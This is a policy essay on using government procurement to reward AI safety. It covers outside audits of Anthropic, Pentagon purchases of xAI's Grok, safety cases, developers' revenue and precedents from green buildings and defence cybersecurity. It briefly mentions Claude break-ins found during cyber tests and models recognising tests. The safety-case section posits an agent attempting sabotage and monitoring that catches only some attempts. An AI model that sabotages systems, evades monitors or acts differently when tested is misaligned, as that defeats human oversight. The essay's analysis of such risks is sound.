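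A careless company with a weaker model might get the same "low risk" verdict for the same reason, so a buyer could easily misread the verdict as praise for the developer. The verdict also becomes less reliable with each new model, because it depends on what the models cannot yet do. An agency that wants to reward good safeguards needs the auditor's opinion of the safeguards themselves.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rating based only on published documents could not have found this. Their review was still "relatively lightweight", because they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

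Preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems too. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 records of cyber tests. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

The fourth case happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review of that model, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic partly because several weeks of public use had passed without major incidents. The January break-in happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that a clean record may only mean that nobody has found the incident yet.

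For the November review, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that study. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

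ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason for them is fair, since a public explanation of the speed-up might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But a government could make confidential access to the full findings a condition of the contract.

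A buyer can learn a good deal about Anthropic from these reviews, but little about how it compares with its competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* does describe a pilot assessment of several companies at once, which included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but not xAI. While audits are voluntary, the companies that most need one can decline, and those that volunteer give critics more material. An agency should therefore treat a missing audit as worse than an audit with some bad findings.

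### A promise that six companies made

The White House accord of September 2026 could fill some of these gaps. Its signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported in December that the six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They have until 31 December to hire auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

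The promise cannot help a buyer choose between companies that have signed it. If an agency gave ten marks to every bidder that had signed, Anthropic and xAI would both get ten, despite scoring 2.66 and 0.65 on the Index. The marks would only give them an advantage over a company outside the accord, which might be a small developer that nobody had invited to sign.

Buyers could use outside audits to tell the companies apart if they looked at the terms of each audit. Anthropic says it has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its results. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Another company could keep the same promise of an outside audit by hiring a consultancy to read its policies and write a private letter. Both companies could truthfully tell an agency that they had an outside auditor.

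An agency could ask each bidder five questions about its audit:

- Did the auditor see internal data and unreleased models, or only documents the company had written?
- Can the company stop the auditor from publishing, and has it done so?
- Who chose the auditor, and does the auditor earn other income from the company?
- Did the audit cover the version that the agency will use?
- What did the auditor find, and what has the company fixed since?

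A purchasing officer can check these factual answers without being able to evaluate a model. They are harder to fake than a policy document because the auditor can contradict them. But they mostly measure the quality of the audit. A company that allows a thorough audit has shown openness even if it fails, so the agency still has to read the findings before treating the company as safe.

If the standards due in January specify what auditors must see and report, all signatories' audit results will be comparable and buyers will be able to score them. If the standards only require each company to have an auditor, the accord will add little to what buyers know.

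### The purchases of Grok

Federal purchases of xAI's Grok offer some evidence of how much published safety ratings matter to buyers now. The Index reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they found that it had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition. Less than two months after the Index came out, the Pentagon added Grok to its GenAI.mil portal.

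| Developer | Index score, July 2026 | GSA offer, November 2026 | Position at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 40% off usage charges | Excluded |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 50% off | On GenAI.mil |
| Google | 2.01 | 47 cents per agency | On GenAI.mil |
| xAI | 0.65 | 42 cents per agency | On GenAI.mil |

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which had the highest score, and kept xAI, which had the lowest. xAI had accepted a term allowing any lawful use and Anthropic had not, so the table suggests that the Pentagon cared far more about that term than about anything the Index measures.

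The Grok case is weaker evidence that officials ignored safety altogether. Emil Michael wanted every major supplier on the same terms, so adding Grok did not mean choosing it over a safer model. Similarly, listing one company in GSA's catalogue does not displace another. Officials may also have tested Grok privately and found it good enough for office work, or added their own filters.

The released contracts do not suggest that the Pentagon supervised xAI more closely to make up for its weaknesses, since the xAI contracts lack the section on oversight that OpenAI's contract has.

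So a failing grade does not keep a company out of federal purchasing. To learn how much weight buyers give to safety, researchers would need tenders in which Grok competed directly with another model and the agency published its scores. Records of orders from the GSA catalogue would also help. If agencies pay more for Claude when they can get Grok for 42 cents, they must value something about Claude, but that could just as well be its capability as its safety.

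### Safety cases

A buyer can avoid ranking developers by asking each one to show that its system is safe enough for the job. Engineers call this a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For frontier AI, the argument usually takes one of three forms: the model cannot cause a given harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it.

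Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has much the same structure. In the part on misalignment, the company makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reviewer can accept one claim and reject another, which is how METR could agree that the risk was low while giving little credit to the safeguards.

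Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to manage its computer network and will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the agent deliberately causes serious damage. The developer submits a safety case, which argues that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent would try and that monitoring would stop 95 percent of attempts. The remaining risk is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, so the case succeeds. An independent assessor then tests the monitoring by attacking it and finds that it stops only 80 percent of attempts. The risk becomes 0.01 × 0.20, or 1 in 500, and the case fails. The agency now knows that the developer has to improve the monitoring, which it could not have learned from a total score of 74 out of 100.

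The 1 in 100 figure is the weak part of this calculation. Nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to attempt sabotage, and a developer that wants the contract has an incentive to choose a low figure. The agency can ask whether the case would still succeed if the true figure were five times higher. If not, the agency could give the agent fewer permissions so that a successful attempt would do less damage.

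Developers also write their own safety cases, and a long, polished one may impress an official who cannot follow it. An agency would need an assessor to find the flaws, and assessors with the right skills are scarce. The cost would make little sense for a 42-cent chatbot that drafts emails, but would be easier to justify for systems that propose targets, run networks or decide who receives benefits.

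A safety case also depends on the model and safeguards it describes. If the developer replaces the model or loosens a filter, the agency has to check which claims still hold. The agency would learn of such changes through the notices that GSA's new clause requires.

With a safety case, as with any threshold, developers get no credit for exceeding the standard. The agency could still give extra marks for a few things an assessor can verify, such as how well the developer protects its models from theft. It would not have to decide whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, a comparison on which three reviewers could reverse the Index's ranking.

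## Whether government purchasing changes what developers do

Developers will change their safeguards to win government contracts only if the contracts matter to them. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or an average of $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, the agreement could have supplied at most about 0.15 percent of the quarter's revenue.

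### How much money is at stake

The Pentagon could order up to the ceiling but may have spent much less. Anthropic also sold to civilian agencies and through contractors, though. In March 2026 the company expected more than $500 million a year from public-sector customers, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That is about $125 million a quarter, or 0.7 percent of third-quarter revenue.

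A contract of fixed size matters less as a developer grows. Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 1,200 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025. Nine months of Pentagon spending at the contract's ceiling would have been $75 million, or 2.9 percent of the 2025 figure and 0.2 percent of the 2026 figure.

The result is similar for OpenAI, which is smaller. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Its own $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, would come to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.4 percent of that revenue.

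The whole federal government spends more on AI than one Pentagon office does. CSET puts federal contract awards for AI at $3.3 billion in 2022, out of more than $760 billion for all contracts. If a single developer had won all the AI awards, it would have received $825 million a quarter, or 4.9 percent of Anthropic's recent revenue. Agencies had hardly begun to buy chatbots in 2022, so this figure is only a rough guide to what they could spend now.

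A government contract can justify the cost of a safeguard even if it provides only a small share of a developer's revenue. An agreement worth up to $100 million a year could easily justify a $6 million monitoring team, but not a long delay to a new model. Anthropic now earns about $5.7 billion a month, so losing 2 percent of one month's revenue to a delay would cost it about $113 million, more than the Pentagon could have paid it in a year.

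### Losses beyond the contract

Anthropic told the court in March that it stood to lose far more than its Pentagon agreement. Some of the losses its executives listed had already begun, but the largest were forecasts.

| Loss described in the March filings | Amount | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A financial technology customer reduced its contract | From $10m to $5m | Happened |
| A customer paused a contract | $15m | Happened |
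| Talks with financial institutions | About $180m combined | Disrupted, outcome unknown |
| A partner replaced Claude in a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100m in expected revenue | Switch happened, revenue was a forecast |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150m a year | Predicted |
| All public-sector business | More than $500m a year | At risk if defence contractors left |
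| Revenue from defence contractors and similar customers | 50 to 100 percent | Predicted |
| The whole company's 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions" | Predicted |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. The two definite changes to existing contracts total $20 million. If "multiple billions" means at least two, the largest forecast is at least 20 times the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said this forecast allowed for the possibility that some customers would not interpret the government's ban as broadly as possible. But Anthropic was asking a judge for urgent help, so it had reason to emphasise the danger.

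Anthropic's revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second. This does not prove the forecast wrong, because Judge Lin had blocked most of the measures by then and Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. In its October prospectus for investors, Anthropic still described the damage as a possibility, saying it "may experience material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

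The dispute also made Anthropic popular with AI safety advocates and critics of President Trump, and the extra usage briefly helped take Claude to the top of the US App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). A developer with mostly private customers may therefore recover some of what it loses by refusing a government's terms.

A government's decision can cost a developer more than the government's own purchases, partly because contractors may also have to stop using the developer's products. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members faced "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". To keep Pentagon contracts, some had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that, under the designation the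 D.C. Circuit upheld, contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if told to.

Developers also value government contracts for the business that may follow. Anthropic's annualized public-sector revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company expected it to reach several billion dollars within five years. Classified work is especially valuable because few companies have permission to do it and vetting can take more than a year.

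Other buyers may also follow the government's lead. A bank that cannot evaluate a frontier model itself, for example, may treat an official label as a warning. One financial technology customer with no reported role in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon halved its contract, telling the company that the "situation" made it unwilling to commit more money.

Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions on military use before the government penalised it, but it kept the two bans it described as essential to its purpose, even under the threat of losing billions.

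### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI, Google and xAI had begun to relax their safeguards for the military before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. On 19 February, eight days before Hegseth's deadline, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that all three had lifted their ordinary safeguards for use on unclassified Pentagon systems and were negotiating over classified ones. The threat to Anthropic did not start those talks, though it may have hurried them.

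OpenAI then agreed to all lawful uses but kept control of its safety stack. Google went further in late April, when it extended its existing Pentagon contract to classified networks. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as more permissive than OpenAI's.

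Google's contract covers the two uses that Anthropic wanted to ban. It says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no way to enforce this, because it has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to 9to5Google. If officials and Google disagreed about whether a system had enough human oversight, the officials' view would prevail.

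Employee protests and several resignations led Google to decide in 2018 not to renew its part in Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 agreement, Fortune (2026) reports, but management went ahead with it. Google had still turned down some Pentagon work that February, when it left a $100 million prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

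On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Emil Michael said the department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). A developer that held out for restrictions now had less bargaining power, because the Pentagon could turn to several others.

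Money alone does not explain these agreements well, since a contract of this size means little to a company like Google. The companies may have wanted access to classified work, Anthropic's former place in it, or good relations with an administration that had just shown how it treated a supplier that refused. Some executives may also believe that the military should have the best tools. It is unclear from the agreements which motive mattered most.

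| Change | What is known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and xAI lift ordinary safeguards on unclassified Pentagon systems | Reported in February 2026 |
| All three allow any lawful use on classified systems | Agreed |
| Google changes its filters for the government | Promised in the contract when officials ask |
| Developers meet government security rules | Claude received authorisation for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025 |
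| Developers weaken the public versions of their models | Predicted by critics |
| Developers strengthen safeguards across the company to win contracts | Predicted by supporters |

Most of the observed changes loosen safeguards, as the buyer asked. They are evidence that purchasing can influence developers, but not that developers would respond as readily to a request for stronger safeguards. A developer can easily switch off a filter for one customer, whereas better monitoring or protection against theft takes skilled staff and may slow other work.

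The security authorisations are the closest thing to a safety preference that has worked. Anthropic met the federal rules that applied before agencies could use Claude for sensitive work. The eight companies in the May announcement agreed to provide resources to run their AI in environments that meet the rules for secret and more sensitive data. But these rules mainly protect the systems that hold government data, so a developer could comply and still guard its research computers badly.

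### Green buildings in California

Researchers have measured the effects of purchasing rules more carefully outside AI. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied whether, when cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, private developers met the standard too. The standard was usually LEED, a certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council. Buildings earn points towards it for features ranging from bicycle racks to the clean-up of polluted land.

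Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. They compared cities that adopted a purchasing rule with similar cities that did not, matching them on size, population and environmental attitudes. They measured attitudes using data such as votes on environmental ballot measures and the share of local cars that were Toyota Priuses. They left seven cities out of the group of adopters because they had also imposed green rules on private builders.

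Private developers registered more buildings for LEED certification in the cities with green purchasing rules than in the matched cities. More local architects, contractors and other professionals also passed the LEED exam. Both effects also appeared in neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own. The neighbouring cities' results make the finding more convincing, because a city that adopts a green purchasing rule may have been about to build greener anyway.

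Simcoe and Toffel think property developers were reluctant to adopt the standard until more builders knew it, while builders were reluctant to train until more customers wanted it. City contracts gave builders a reason to train. To test this explanation, they used purchasing rules in distant cities to estimate how the supply of trained professionals affected private developers' adoption of the standard, and new construction to estimate how adoption affected the supply. Each increased the other. They found no sign that the rules worked better in greener cities, which suggests that the rules didn't work mainly by making people more aware of LEED.

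The study has limits even as evidence about buildings. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured, and the four largest cities had no suitable match. Cities averaged fewer than two private registrations each over the eight years. Registration shows only that a developer intends to seek a certificate. LEED rewards design more than measured energy use, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed.

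Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result where government buys little of the product, where suppliers get few direct benefits, or where standards are already mature. Government accounted for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, but it accounts for a far smaller share of Anthropic's revenue. Builders also had a financial reason to comply, since the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project and certified buildings rented for 3 to 5 percent more.

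AI fits the third condition better, because its safety standards are still new. AI auditing also faces a very similar deadlock. Few assessors can examine a frontier developer, partly because few customers pay for assessments, and developers can cite the shortage as a reason for not being assessed. If several governments required audits, more people would have a reason to train as assessors, and they could also work for private customers. A purchasing rule might therefore increase the supply of auditors more than it improves any single developer's safeguards.

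Simcoe and Toffel also note that a sharp cut-off, like the minimum mark in the tender between Alder and Birch, can lead suppliers to settle just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better.

### Hiring by federal contractors

A purchasing rule can also have effects that last after the contract ends. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), by the economist Conrad Miller, examines a rule that for decades required larger federal contractors to take active steps to recruit and promote workers from minority groups. It compares workplaces that came under the rule at different times, and follows some of them after their employers stopped being contractors.

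The Black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the rule first applied to it. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rule stopped applying. Miller argues that this was partly because the rule had led employers to find better ways of screening applicants, which remained useful.

Winning or losing a federal contract can change a company in other ways, so the timing of contracts provides weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would. The effect is also modest. Still, the explanation suggests that some AI safeguards might be more likely than others to survive the loss of a government customer. A developer that has built a secure system for storing its models has little reason to dismantle it, but it could quickly remove a filter and would be tempted to if the filter annoyed other customers.

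President Trump revoked the order behind the hiring rule in January 2025. A safety preference could be just as short-lived, so governments would do better to use their leverage on safeguards that developers would keep for their own reasons after the preference ended.

### Cybersecurity for defence suppliers

The Pentagon's attempt to improve its suppliers' cybersecurity is the closest precedent for using government purchasing to improve AI safety, and it shows how much such efforts depend on checking whether suppliers comply. In 2002, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the job of writing security standards for federal information systems. Purchasing rules later required suppliers to use specific security controls. At first, the Pentagon let companies certify their own compliance.

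A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were failing to meet many of the controls, including some of the most basic. The sample was too small to show how common the problem was across the defence industry, but it did show that a signed statement could not be trusted, even where the standard was detailed and false statements carried legal risk.

According to CSET, the Pentagon responded with three levels of assessment. A company's self-assessment earned low confidence, a review of its security plans and an interview earned medium confidence, and an on-site inspection earned high confidence. The Pentagon also proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which would have required most suppliers to be inspected before they could win a contract.

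After suppliers and government agencies objected to the bureaucracy and to the use of outside auditors, the Pentagon revised its plan, cutting the number of suppliers that needed an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment and certificate would cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for assessing itself. Neither estimate includes the cost of the security measures.

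The Pentagon began writing the revised scheme into contracts only in November 2025, six years after the audit, and relied mainly on self-assessment in the first year. Suppliers who expect officials to retreat have little reason to spend money early. Outside audits of AI developers may meet the same resistance, although only a handful of frontier developers would need inspecting.

CSET still considers cybersecurity a good model, because companies often extend government requirements to their commercial business and NIST's framework has become a "de facto standard" around the world. This evidence is weaker than Simcoe and Toffel's on buildings. Companies had their own reasons to adopt a security framework as attacks became more common, and CSET does not compare them with similar companies that had no government customers. Adopting a framework is also easier than following it, as the nine contractors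 showed.

### Standards, checks and buying power in AI

Government purchasing changed suppliers' behavior most where suppliers knew what to do, someone else could check whether they had done it, and the buyer was important to them. AI purchasing meets some of these conditions.

| Feature | Green buildings | Contractors' hiring | Cybersecurity | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | LEED points | Written plans and goals | NIST controls | For data security, but not for most model safeguards |
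| Independent check | Green Building Council | Government reviews | Weak at first, then partly strengthened | Mostly voluntary |
| Large buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for defence suppliers | No, for the largest developers |
| Benefit without the contract | Higher rents | Better screening of applicants | Fewer break-ins | High for model security, lower for preventing harm to outsiders |

Governments could fix the first two weaknesses by writing narrow standards and requiring audits on terms that developers do not control. Governments cannot easily become larger customers, because developers' private revenue is growing quickly, but several could set the same requirements.

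Private customers could add much more pressure. Financial Express reports that by the end of September, around 250 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the previous year. That is at least $2.5 billion in total, or 25 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. If those companies asked for the same audit as the government, Anthropic would have a strong reason to pass it.

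Other buyers are most likely to copy requirements that protect them, such as proof that a developer can protect their data from intruders. Governments may have to provide most of the reward for safeguards that mainly protect people other than the buyer.
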